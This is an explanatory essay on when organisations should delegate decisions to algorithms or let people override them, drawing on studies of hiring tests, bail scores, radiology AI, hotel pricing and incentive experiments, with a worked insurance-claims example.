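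$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\,] \ge t$$

Here $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the agent's expectation and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the principal's. For example, whenever the principal learns that the agent expects a repair to cost at least $5,000, she must then expect it to cost at least that much too. If their values may differ, the difference must also be close to zero, and few machines could meet these conditions.

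Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. The principal needs only to expect better average results across the cases likely to arise, and greater accuracy can make up for some difference in values. Herrmann and colleagues note that people hand their investments to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. An insurer can be right to let a machine decide stolen-bicycle claims but wrong to let the same machine decide flood claims.

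Herrmann and colleagues add that a capable agent may face different problems than the principal would have. An insurer that found 5% of claims were unusual under its old paper form may find a different share once customers can file from a phone in one minute, so it should measure again after the change.

### Who is right when they disagree

So far either the machine or the clerk has decided each claim. Many organisations instead let a person override the machine's recommendation, assuming the person will add knowledge the machine lacks. Whether this works depends on how often the person is right when the two disagree.

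Suppose the machine doesn't influence the clerk's judgment of each claim, and their errors are independent. On ordinary claims, the machine is wrong and the clerk right in $0.02 \times 0.94$, or 1.9%, of cases. The clerk is wrong and the machine right in $0.98 \times 0.06$, or 5.9%. When they disagree about an ordinary claim, the clerk is therefore right only 24% of the time. By the same calculation, the clerk is right in 86% of disagreements about unusual claims.

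If 5% of claims were unusual, the clerk would be right in 41% of disagreements, so overriding the machine every time would make decisions worse. If 20% were unusual, the clerk would be right in 64%. A clerk who recognised the unusual claims and overrode the machine only on those would improve decisions in both cases. People who override machines at work could be doing this, or they could be replacing good recommendations with their own mistakes.

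### Overruling a job test and a bail score

A manager who hires someone with a poor test score may have noticed something in the interview or may just have liked the candidate, and the records alone don't show which. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a way to tell using data from 15 firms that hired for jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. Each applicant answered an online questionnaire and received a rating of green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone.

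After firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer. That mattered to the firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted an exception each time a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went without a job. They divided the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of hires. For example, suppose four greens and four yellows apply and the manager hires one of each. The yellow got the job over three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8. The average applicant was in a pool where managers made 24% of the possible exceptions.

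In one model of hiring, a manager values a worker at $(1-k)a + kb$, where $a$ is the worker's value to the firm, $b$ is whatever else attracts the manager, and $k$ is the strength of that bias. Managers make more exceptions when they have better private information about $a$ or when $k is larger, but better information improves their hires while a larger $k$ worsens them. So if managers who make more exceptions tend to hire better workers, the main cause is probably knowledge, and if they tend to hire worse ones, it is probably bias or poor judgement.

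Among 555 managers, those who overruled the hiring test more often hired people who left sooner, even after Hoffman and colleagues accounted for applicants' test scores. In the firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that managers were trading length of stay for productivity. But the freedom to overrule was not assigned at random, and some managers may have had applicants who were weaker in ways the scores did not capture, which could explain both the exceptions and the early departures. In the 2018 published version, Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, "not only because they have superior private information," which leaves room for some exceptions to have been good ones.

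*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges decided which defendants to release before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. A simple points system, based on facts such as age and previous arrests, recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

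A more lenient judge may see more misconduct simply because she releases more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores. They couldn't observe how the people a judge detained would have behaved, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

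They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 15.9% of the people they released went on to commit misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. The 1.2-point gap is only slightly larger than the estimate's standard error of one point, but it suggests the judges were not detaining the riskiest people.

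The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this was more than luck, since judges who did relatively well in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half too. The estimates are too noisy to identify each good judge, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group likely to contain the better ones with the rest. Experience, politics and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

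When the researchers trained a more sophisticated algorithm on the same information, it lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average and did better than 95% of judges. The results were similar when they counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges' poor results probably don't come from caring more about serious crimes. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

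Later work shows that such systems do influence judges. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 40%. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct changed little, so judges can follow a machine's recommendations more closely without making better use of them.

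### Useful knowledge, badly combined

The bail judges usually decided from a short written report, before hearings that lasted less than five minutes. Professionals with richer information might be expected to add more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised November 2025) tested this with 227 radiologists. They read chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimates, with the patient's history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A panel of five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

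The AI dated from 2019 and used only the images, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Even so, seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain.

The patient's history, which the AI lacked, reduced the radiologists' errors by a modest 4.0% on average. Someone who perfectly combined the AI's estimates with the radiologist's own judgement would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

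To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with and without the AI. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times (\text{AI's evidence}) + d \times (\text{own log-odds})$$

Independent pieces of evidence add up on a log-odds scale. A perfect reader would have $b = d = 1$, and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added to her own reading. The researchers estimated $d$ at 0.87 and $b$ at 0.26. With $b$ at 0.26, if the AI's evidence was strong enough to multiply the odds of disease by nine, the radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.8.

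The radiologists did worse because they treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% chance of it. Taken alone, that estimate points towards disease. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to give 60%, then 30% is lower than expected and she should lower her own estimate. If she ignores the overlap, she raises it instead. Giving the AI too little weight would have wasted some of its value, but could not by itself have made the radiologists worse.

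*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, reports experiments in which people forecast demand for products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had that information.

A clerk who always averages the machine's repair estimate with their own would make two kinds of error. Suppose the machine estimates $4,000. If the clerk knows about underfloor heating that the machine missed, and correctly estimates $8,000, the average is $6,000, which relies too much on the machine. If the machine is right and the clerk, knowing nothing extra, guesses $5,000, the average is $4,500, which relies on it too little. Telling the clerk to trust the machine more, or less, would improve one estimate and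 worsen the other.

If people combine information badly, it may be better to keep them apart from the machine. Agarwal and colleagues used a version of the delegation standard to divide the X-rays. For each level of the AI's estimate, they chose between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who could see the AI's estimate, by minimising

$$m\,V + C$$

where $m$ is the dollar cost of a missed diagnosis, $V$ is the expected harm from errors, measured in missed diagnoses, and $C$ is the cost of the reader's time. They set $C$ at $10 for a radiologist and zero for the AI.

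For one common finding, airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The division that minimised errors also saved $5 of radiologists' time per case, compared with having them read every case unaided. If radiologists could combine the AI's estimate with their own reading perfectly, far more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help. But the AI should still decide 21% of cases alone when a missed diagnosis costs $10,000, because the radiologist would never change the decision in those cases.

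The experiment tested one condition at a time and used past cases, so a hospital could not simply copy this division. A newer system that also reads the patient's notes would reduce the radiologists' advantage. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to generative AI. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests lack of effort was not the main problem.

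### When people leave the old decision in place

People can also under-delegate by doing nothing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied room prices at nine hotels. An outside company's algorithm recommended prices, and each hotel's manager could accept them with one click, enter different ones, or leave the old ones in place. For a given room and date, managers changed the price about once a month, while the algorithm changed its recommendation about four times as often.

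When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. That figure can overstate their reliance on the machine because it excludes the times they left a price unchanged. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%. Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm set prices would have reduced those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel.

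About 80% of the gain from delegation would have come from changing prices more often. The managers could get precise information about demand but rarely took the time to use it. A person's accuracy after careful thought matters little if they seldom have time for it. For example, an insurer that measures a clerk's error rate on a quiet afternoon would underestimate the rate on busier days.

Garcia and colleagues infer that the company exaggerated its recommended price changes by about 20% to make slow managers act sooner. Managers who expect exaggeration have good reason to discount the advice, so some of their departures from it were sensible. Delegating the decision to the machine would remove the reason to exaggerate.

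These gains come from a statistical model of how managers behave, and no hotel tried full delegation in the study. They are gains in hotel revenue, which doesn't show whether guests would have been better off.

### Why a supervisor may never find out

People could correct their bad habits if they saw how each decision turned out, but they often see only some of the results. A firm does not learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a judge does not learn whether a detained defendant would have come to court. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) proves that such gaps can stop a supervisor from ever learning whether a machine is better than she is.

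In one model, a doctor and a machine each judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She makes the best choice she can for each patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine. Only a biopsy shows whether the machine was right, so she revises her opinion of it only after ordering one.

Consider a time when she trusts the machine enough to order biopsies only for the patients it flags. Let $p$ be the share of patients who are ill. The better type of machine flags a share $\alpha_B$ of ill patients and a share $\phi_B$ of healthy ones, while the worse type flags $\alpha_W$ and $\phi_W$. If the machine is in fact the better type, her trust, measured in log-odds, changes on average by

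$$p\,\alpha_B \ln\frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_W} \;-\; (1-p)\,\phi_B \ln\frac{\phi_W}{\phi_B}$$

per patient. The left-hand term is the trust gained from correct flags and the right-hand term is the trust lost from false alarms.

Suppose the better machine flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while the worse one flags 60% and 30%. If 10% of patients are ill, the better machine will correctly flag nine patients in every hundred and wrongly flag another nine. Each correct flag raises the doctor's trust in the machine by 0.41, and each false alarm lowers it by 1.10, so her trust falls even though the machine is better than she is. The machine also correctly clears 81 healthy patients, but she orders no biopsies for them, so these correct results don't raise her trust.

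Once her trust has fallen far enough, she goes back to her own judgement. She orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine had cleared, and the results show that it was often right. Her trust recovers and she starts to follow the machine again, until false alarms lower her trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when few enough patients are ill. In the example, if more than about 23% of patients are ill, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is better.

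When illness is common, the doctor may become convinced that the machine is better than she is, even if it is worse. In the example, this can happen when more than about 58% of patients are ill. Most biopsies then confirm the machine's flags, and nobody discovers the ill patients it missed.

A doctor who has no prejudice against machines and reasons correctly from the biopsies she sees can still overrule a better machine indefinitely. An observer might mistake this for algorithm aversion, but telling her to be more open-minded would not help. She needs results from cases where she would not have acted. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from machines "constantly, not just selectively." A hospital cannot order biopsies at random, but an insurer can have an experienced clerk re-examine a random sample of settled claims.

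The result is a mathematical proof, so it does not show how often supervisors get stuck. But the conditions it requires are common. Few insurance claims are fraudulent, for example, and an insurer usually learns the truth only about those it investigates.

### Useful and harmful overrides

The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. The better and worse bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. But in a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on race and other demographic facts. In court, the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct.

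A useful override is therefore based on a fact that affects the outcome and that the machine has not already taken into account, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. A judge who detains someone because of previous arrests that are already in the score counts them twice. The radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of a shadow as independent of their own.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that telling people which inputs an algorithm had used helped them choose when to depart from its recommendation. People also have to give full weight to any fact the algorithm lacked, and follow the recommendation when they have no such fact, instead of always settling somewhere between the recommendation and their own judgment.

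The reason for an override should also come from the case itself. When a released defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The arrest was memorable but gave the judges almost no information about those defendants, and the added detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

Expertise can justify departing from standard advice. Angelova and colleagues cite a finding by Finkelstein and others that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. However, Angelova and colleagues also cite a finding by Abaluck and others that differences between patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat.

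The machines in the hiring, bail and X-ray studies were simple by current standards and used few facts about each case. People overruling them had more opportunity to add useful information than they would with a system that reads the whole file, yet most still did worse than the machines. This is strong evidence against overruling routine recommendations on a general impression. It is weaker evidence against overruling them because of a rare, decisive fact, since a few excellent overrides would barely change an average over thousands of hires or defendants.

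The information in the covering note gives a clerk good reason to override the machine and pay for the kitchen floor, but a newspaper's criticism of the insurer last week would not justify paying a similar claim that came without such a note.

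## Effort and pay: why employees rely on the machine

A covering note may contain a good reason to overrule the machine, but the clerk can't know that without reading it. Whether the clerk reads it depends on how much effort that takes and how much of the loss from an error falls on the clerk.

### The clerk's own threshold

At the claims desk in the earlier example, an error costs $1,000 and a proper check takes $30 of a clerk's time. Suppose the clerk has a daily quota and stays late without extra pay to meet it, so the whole $30 falls on the clerk. Suppose also that the clerk bears a fifth of the cost of an error, through a smaller bonus, a bad mark or an uneasy conscience. If $u$ is the share of unusual claims, the clerk's own expected costs per claim are

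$$\text{sign unread: } 200\,(0.02+0.58u) = 4 + 116u$$

$$\text{check: } 200\,(0.06+0.14u) + 30 = 42 + 28u$$

The clerk prefers to sign until the share of unusual claims, $u$, reaches 38/88, or about 43%. When the calculation counts everyone's losses, delegation stops being worthwhile at 16%, so the clerk over-delegates between 16% and 43%. If 30% of claims are unusual, for example, signing everything saves the clerk about $12 per claim and costs all parties combined $62.

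More generally, if checking costs the clerk $k$ dollars of effort and the clerk bears a share $s$ of the error cost, the threshold is

$$u_{\text{clerk}} = \frac{0.04 + \dfrac{k}{1000\,s}}{0.44}$$

The ratio of $k$ to $s$ determines the result. A clerk who bears a fifth of both the error cost and the effort ($6) has the same 16% threshold as the organisation. A clerk who bears all of the effort but less than 7.5% of the error cost signs everything, even if every claim is unusual. Under the formula, a clerk can also under-delegate. A clerk on hourly pay with no quota, for whom checking is no burden, would check whenever more than 9% of claims are unusual. Between 9% and 16%, the insurer pays for checking time that isn't worth its cost.

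The insurer might not object to the clerk's choice. If it counts only its own losses, it has the same 43% threshold, so its managers would think a clerk who signs nearly everything is efficient.

All this assumes that the clerk can't distinguish unusual claims from ordinary ones before checking. A clerk who could would check the unusual claims, even while bearing only a fifth of the error cost, because signing one would cost the clerk $120 and checking it $70. The clerk would sign the ordinary claims, because signing one would cost $4 and checking it $42. Both choices would also be best for everyone together. Poor incentives do harm in this example because the clerk has to pay for the check before learning whether the claim needed it.

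### Why the machine fails more often than its test scores suggest

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, examines machines whose reliability varies sharply between tasks that look alike. He places tasks along a line. At scattered points the machine has the correct answer, and between two such points it has to interpolate. The correct answer wanders at random along the line, so the interpolation gets riskier with distance. For a task at position $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error is

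$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

which is zero at either end and largest in the middle. Long gaps therefore contain the worst errors, and the user can't see where the gaps are.

Gans explains the effect on users with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span over the distance walked is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. If the walker needs an average below 6 metres, the engineer's figure makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Similarly, a better model makes fewer errors, but they are still concentrated in certain areas.

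A benchmark that takes one question from each gap gives the engineer's average. Users meet long gaps more often because more tasks fall inside them. If $v$ is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean, the average gap that users meet is $1+v^2$ times the plain average. For the bridge, $v^2 = 0.36$, and $5 \times 1.36$ gives 6.8 metres again. If the known points fall entirely at random, $v = 1$ and the average gap that users meet is twice the plain average.

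Gans then adds a worker who can avoid a private effort cost by delegating. Let $B$ be the machine's reliability as measured by the benchmark: the error the organisation can tolerate divided by the average error in the test. Using the machine on every task benefits the organisation only if $B$ is at least $1+v^2$. A worker who saves effort worth $e$ per task, where a perfect answer is worth 1, will accept a less reliable machine. The worker over-delegates when

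$$\frac{1+v^2}{1+e} \;\le\; B \;<\; 1+v^2$$

With an effort cost of $e = 0.25$, the ranges are:

| Spacing of the known points | $v^2$ | Worker over-delegates when $B$ is between |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even | 0 | 0.80 and 1.00 |
| Like the bridge | 0.36 | 1.09 and 1.36 |
| Entirely random | 1 | 1.60 and 2.00 |

The range widens as reliability becomes more uneven. It also moves above 1, the score at which an organisation that trusts the benchmark would adopt the machine. With random spacing and a score of 1.8, managers would see the machine pass its test and workers use it gladly, but the organisation would lose on the average task. Gans then expects a familiar sequence: errors come to light, trust falls, and staff informally restrict the machine to the tasks they think are safe.

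The effect of unevenness depends on how the organisation tests the machine. If it measures reliability on the tasks its workers handle, the range is 0.80 to 1.00 in all three rows. An insurer can do this by testing the machine on a random sample of its own claims instead of relying on the vendor's benchmark.

Gans also leaves the worker's effort out of the organisation's side of the comparison. His workers bear the full loss from the machine's errors, so if the organisation counted their effort, they and the organisation would agree. At the claims desk, both sides include the $30, and the clerk over-delegates because most of the loss from errors falls on other people. Employers who mistake one situation for the other will choose the wrong remedy. Overworked staff are delegating sensibly when the effort they save is worth more than the loss from the resulting errors, even if their manager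 dislikes it.

### A better machine and a less careful recruiter

As a machine improves, a check is less likely to find an error, so people have less reason to check. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua shows how this could make the final decisions worse. In his model, a recruiter who makes the effort to check always gets the right answer, and the burden of that effort equals a fraction $C$ of the value of a right answer. The recruiter checks only when the chance that a candidate is suitable, given the machine's output, is between $C$ and $1-C$.

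Suppose $C$ is 0.1. If the machine puts a candidate's chance at 85%, the recruiter checks and makes no mistake. If a better machine raises that figure to 93%, the recruiter accepts the candidate unchecked and is wrong 7% of the time. Decisions are perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter always checks, and with a perfect machine, because it makes no errors. With machines in between, some errors get through. The same model implies that algorithm aversion is helpful, since people who underrate the machine check more. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that checking always finds the truth.

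To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to each screen 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, and told the recruiters to judge mathematical ability alone, so he could check every decision against a real test score. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or the true answers presented as an AI's recommendations. Each recruiter with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

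The recruiters had 12 practice applications with feedback. These are the average results for the other 32, after adjustment for differences between recruiters:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of clicks to open parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

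The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.5$). On a ten-point scale that also factored in the recruiters' confidence, the gap was borderline statistically significant ($p$ of 0.05 to 0.06).

The table also suggests that recruiters relied too little on the 85% AI, not too much. Following it every time would have made them right about 85% of the time, but they were right only 74% of the time. They overruled it on about 26% of applications, and the averages imply that only about three in ten of those overrides were correct. These recruiters made little effort to check, yet they still overruled the AI far too often. Recruiters given the perfect AI had been told it was almost always correct, but even they overruled it on 15% of applications, and they were wrong each time.

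So less effort doesn't necessarily mean more delegation. A person can skim a file and overrule a good recommendation on a quick impression. An employer with the 85% AI would have done best in this experiment by letting it decide alone. The recruiters had little chance to do better, because they saw a short application and had to ignore everything except mathematics. A claims clerk with a covering note and a telephone can learn more from a careful check, so inattention could do more harm there than it did in this experiment.

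### When a machine makes people think harder

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent one and a half times as long on each application as those with no AI, so a machine can also increase effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how this can happen. In the model, a person reduces their uncertainty through attention, and the more they reduce it, the more mental effort it takes. The machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information that takes no effort to obtain, and the person decides whether to investigate further.

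Let a right decision be worth 1 and let $\lambda$ be the cost of attention, which is higher for someone who is rushed or doing several things at once. The person looks into a case only if the chance that, say, a claim is valid lies between

$$\frac{1}{e^{1/\lambda}+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

For a busy clerk with $\lambda = 1$, those limits are 27% and 73%. Suppose that 20% of one kind of claim are valid. Without a machine, the clerk refuses them all unread, because a 20% chance of validity isn't worth the effort of investigating. Now suppose a machine compares the claims with the policy records and proves that 60% of them are invalid. Half of the remaining claims are valid, so the clerk's estimate for those rises to 50%, which makes them worth reading. The clerk therefore reads 40% of the claims when the machine is used.

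Boyacı and colleagues prove that this kind of input always improves overall accuracy but can increase one type of error. The clerk who used to refuse everything and now reads the doubtful files will sometimes pay an invalid claim by mistake, which never happened before, but will leave far fewer valid claims unpaid. They also prove that effort rises only when attention is scarce enough. A clerk with plenty of time would already have been reading the files, and the machine would reduce that work.

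The machine in this model supplies facts, while the one at the claims desk recommends a decision. A proven fact can leave a question worth the clerk's time, but a confident recommendation suggests that the matter is settled. The model doesn't show how often real clerks respond this way, but it is a reason to doubt that machines always make people lazy.

### Who should have the last word

If the quality of the machine affects how hard people work, an organisation can't decide who should have authority on accuracy alone. In Athey and colleagues' version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the organisation can give authority to the AI, whose choices better match the organisation's interests, or to an employee, who works harder when in charge. When the organisation needs that effort, it becomes more likely to give the employee authority, to spend less on making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an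 AI that may be biased.

In an account of this work for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) describes four arrangements, which the economists distinguish by who is in charge and why the employee makes an effort:

- *Replacement AI* is in charge and needs no help. It has to be very reliable, and the data needed to train it may cost too much.
- *Unreliable AI* is also in charge, but it fails often enough for employees to stay alert and fill the gaps.
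- *Augmentation AI* advises an employee who makes the decision, for example by ranking loan applications, and is good enough to be useful without removing the employee's reason to work.
- *Antagonistic AI* also leaves the employee in charge, but recommends things the employee dislikes. The employee then has to investigate to justify a different choice.

Miller illustrates the last arrangement with hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. An AI trained on their past decisions would share their preference and give them little reason to read the applications. An unbiased AI would recommend other candidates, so the managers would read every application to find arguments for the ones they wanted. The firm would get more effort from the managers, but they would spend it defending their bias. If the firm let the AI overrule them, it would remove their bias from the decision, but they would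 no longer have a reason to read the applications.

In this model, authority motivates employees because they care which option is chosen. A hiring manager, for example, has to work with the new recruit. A claims clerk may never hear from the policyholder again, so the authority to pay the claim gives the clerk little reason to read the file. An insurer could give its clerks a stake, for instance by having them handle complaints about their own refusals. They would probably read more, but they would also pay some claims only to avoid an angry call.

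The suggestion that a firm might deliberately use a less reliable machine needs particular caution, because a worse machine makes sense only where people respond with a great deal of useful effort. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters and the AI were jointly about one percentage point more accurate with the 75% accurate AI than with the 85% accurate one, a difference that could be chance, and recruiters spent 11 more seconds on each application. On any application the recruiters simply let the AI decide, accuracy would have been ten points lower.

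### Does paying for accuracy help?

Paying employees for correct decisions seems the obvious remedy, because the clerk then bears a larger share of the error cost. If that share rises from a fifth to a half, the clerk's threshold falls from 43% to 23%.

Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues tested how pay affects reliance on an algorithm with almost 1,500 participants (*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, 2024; published in *Management Science* in January 2026). Participants estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two-thirds of the participants saw an algorithm's estimate after giving their own and could then revise it. Some participants earned a fixed amount, some earned more for more accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

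Both kinds of incentive led people to spend more time and rely more on the algorithm. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their own estimate towards the algorithm's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for adopting its figure. Pay for performance raised this measure by about 0.09. Someone who estimated $60 and then saw the algorithm's estimate of $100 would therefore move about $3.60 further towards it.

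People spent almost all the extra time on their own estimates, before they had seen the algorithm's, but those estimates did not improve. People with incentives spent hardly any more time deciding what to do with the advice, and among those who received it, incentives did not significantly reduce the final errors. An earlier abstract of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, reported that incentives also improved performance, but the later abstract reports only that they increased effort and reliance.

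This algorithm was much better than the participants at predicting prices, so relying on it more was sensible, and the incentives reduced under-delegation. The experiment doesn't show that incentives would also reduce over-delegation, which would require people to rely less on a machine in the cases it gets wrong. Participants also used the algorithm more when the researchers told them that it included the advice of human experts, especially if they were on fixed pay.

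Incentives had the opposite effect in older experiments. Greiner and colleagues cite studies by Arkes and others (1986) and Ashton (1990), in which people with money at stake put unproductive effort into their own judgments instead of using a helpful formula. Attitudes to algorithms may have changed since then, or the tasks may explain the difference. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) cites a finding by Castelo and others that people resist algorithms more on subjective tasks, such as predicting the results of speed dating.

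The evidence is mixed on whether money helps people rely on machines more appropriately. *Raising the Stakes* reports that performance pressure improved AI-assisted decisions, but paying the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment for accuracy made no significant difference. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made many bad overrides despite an accuracy bonus, but all of them were offered it, so his experiment can't show what effect the bonus had.

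Paying people for accuracy can't correct a false belief about the machine either. In *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (2024), Hanaki, Mao and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for stock price forecasts from an algorithm, from financial experts and from other participants. People valued the algorithm's forecasts most, although these were no better than the others and sometimes worse. Someone who believes the algorithm is better would rely on it with even more conviction if offered a large bonus for accuracy.

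An employer also can't deduct pay for errors it never discovers. Suppose the insurer discovers one wrong decision in ten. To make the clerk bear the full $1,000 expected cost of an error, it would have to deduct $10,000 for each one it discovers, which no clerk could afford. A $500 deduction would average only $50 per error, or 5% of the cost, and a clerk with no other reason to avoid errors would sign everything.

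The employer is also unlikely to find a fair sample of the errors. If audits find half of all wrong payments but only a tenth of wrong refusals are discovered, a clerk loses five times as much, on average, from a wrong payment as from a wrong refusal, and so will refuse when in doubt. A bonus meant to reward accuracy then rewards refusals, and claimants like the policyholder with the burst pipe are worse off than if the clerk had been on a fixed salary. Company quotas for using AI, or penalties for overriding it, would push the clerk further towards signing off on the AI's decisions.

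### Can the employee tell when the machine is wrong?

As with the bail judges, the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. If a machine gets 10 claims in 100 wrong, a clerk who overrules those 10 gets all 100 right, while one who overrules 10 correct recommendations gets only 80 right.

A clerk with strong incentives still needs a way to recognise the 10 claims. In Gans's bridge example, a walker who can see the pylons crosses the 2-metre spans and avoids the 8-metre ones, so even a bridge that is too dangerous on average becomes useful. Gans calls a user *calibrated* if they can see how reliable the machine is on the task in front of them. In his model, a calibrated user always gains something from the machine, while a user without that information may do better not to use it.

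People can try to learn through experience where the machine is reliable, but it may take a long time. In Gans's model, the user tests the machine wherever they are least sure of it and assumes that similar tasks have similar reliability. After $t$ tests, the greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to $\gamma_t / t$, where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ tests can provide. If reliability varies smoothly, $\gamma_t$ grows at most roughly like

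$$(\log t)^{d+1}$$

where $d$ is the number of ways in which tasks can differ. Ignoring constants, 1,000 tests give a limit of about 0.05 when $d = 1$ and more than 100 when $d = 5$. The larger figure guarantees almost nothing, although it doesn't prove that faster learning is impossible. This fits Gans's observation that people soon learn what works in narrow, standardised tasks but struggle with open-ended ones. A clerk might learn quickly how far to trust the machine on stolen bicycles, but much more slowly on water damage, where the age of the pipes, the wording of the policy and the weather can all matter.

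Clerks learn even more slowly when, like the doctor ordering biopsies, they see the outcomes of only some of their decisions. Someone who uses the machine only in cases where it already seems safe won't discover that a new version has improved in other cases. Gans calls this the *abstention trap*, and it leads to under-delegation.

Language models make weak answers harder to spot. An older system might show a blank field or an odd code when it failed, whereas a language model can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. This could have happened because consultants accepted the AI's answers without checking, or because they checked and were persuaded by a plausible argument. Models have improved greatly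 since then and make fewer mistakes, but that also gives users less reason to check.

Making unusual cases easier to recognise can therefore do more than a bonus. Suppose the insurer's screen displays the covering note beside the recommendation, so that the clerk can tell whether a claim is unusual for $5 of effort. The clerk still bears only a fifth of the error cost, but identifying an unusual claim and checking it properly saves the clerk $50. The clerk will therefore glance at every note once more than 10% of claims are unusual. If the clerk couldn't identify unusual claims this way, they would sign everything until 43% of claims were unusual.

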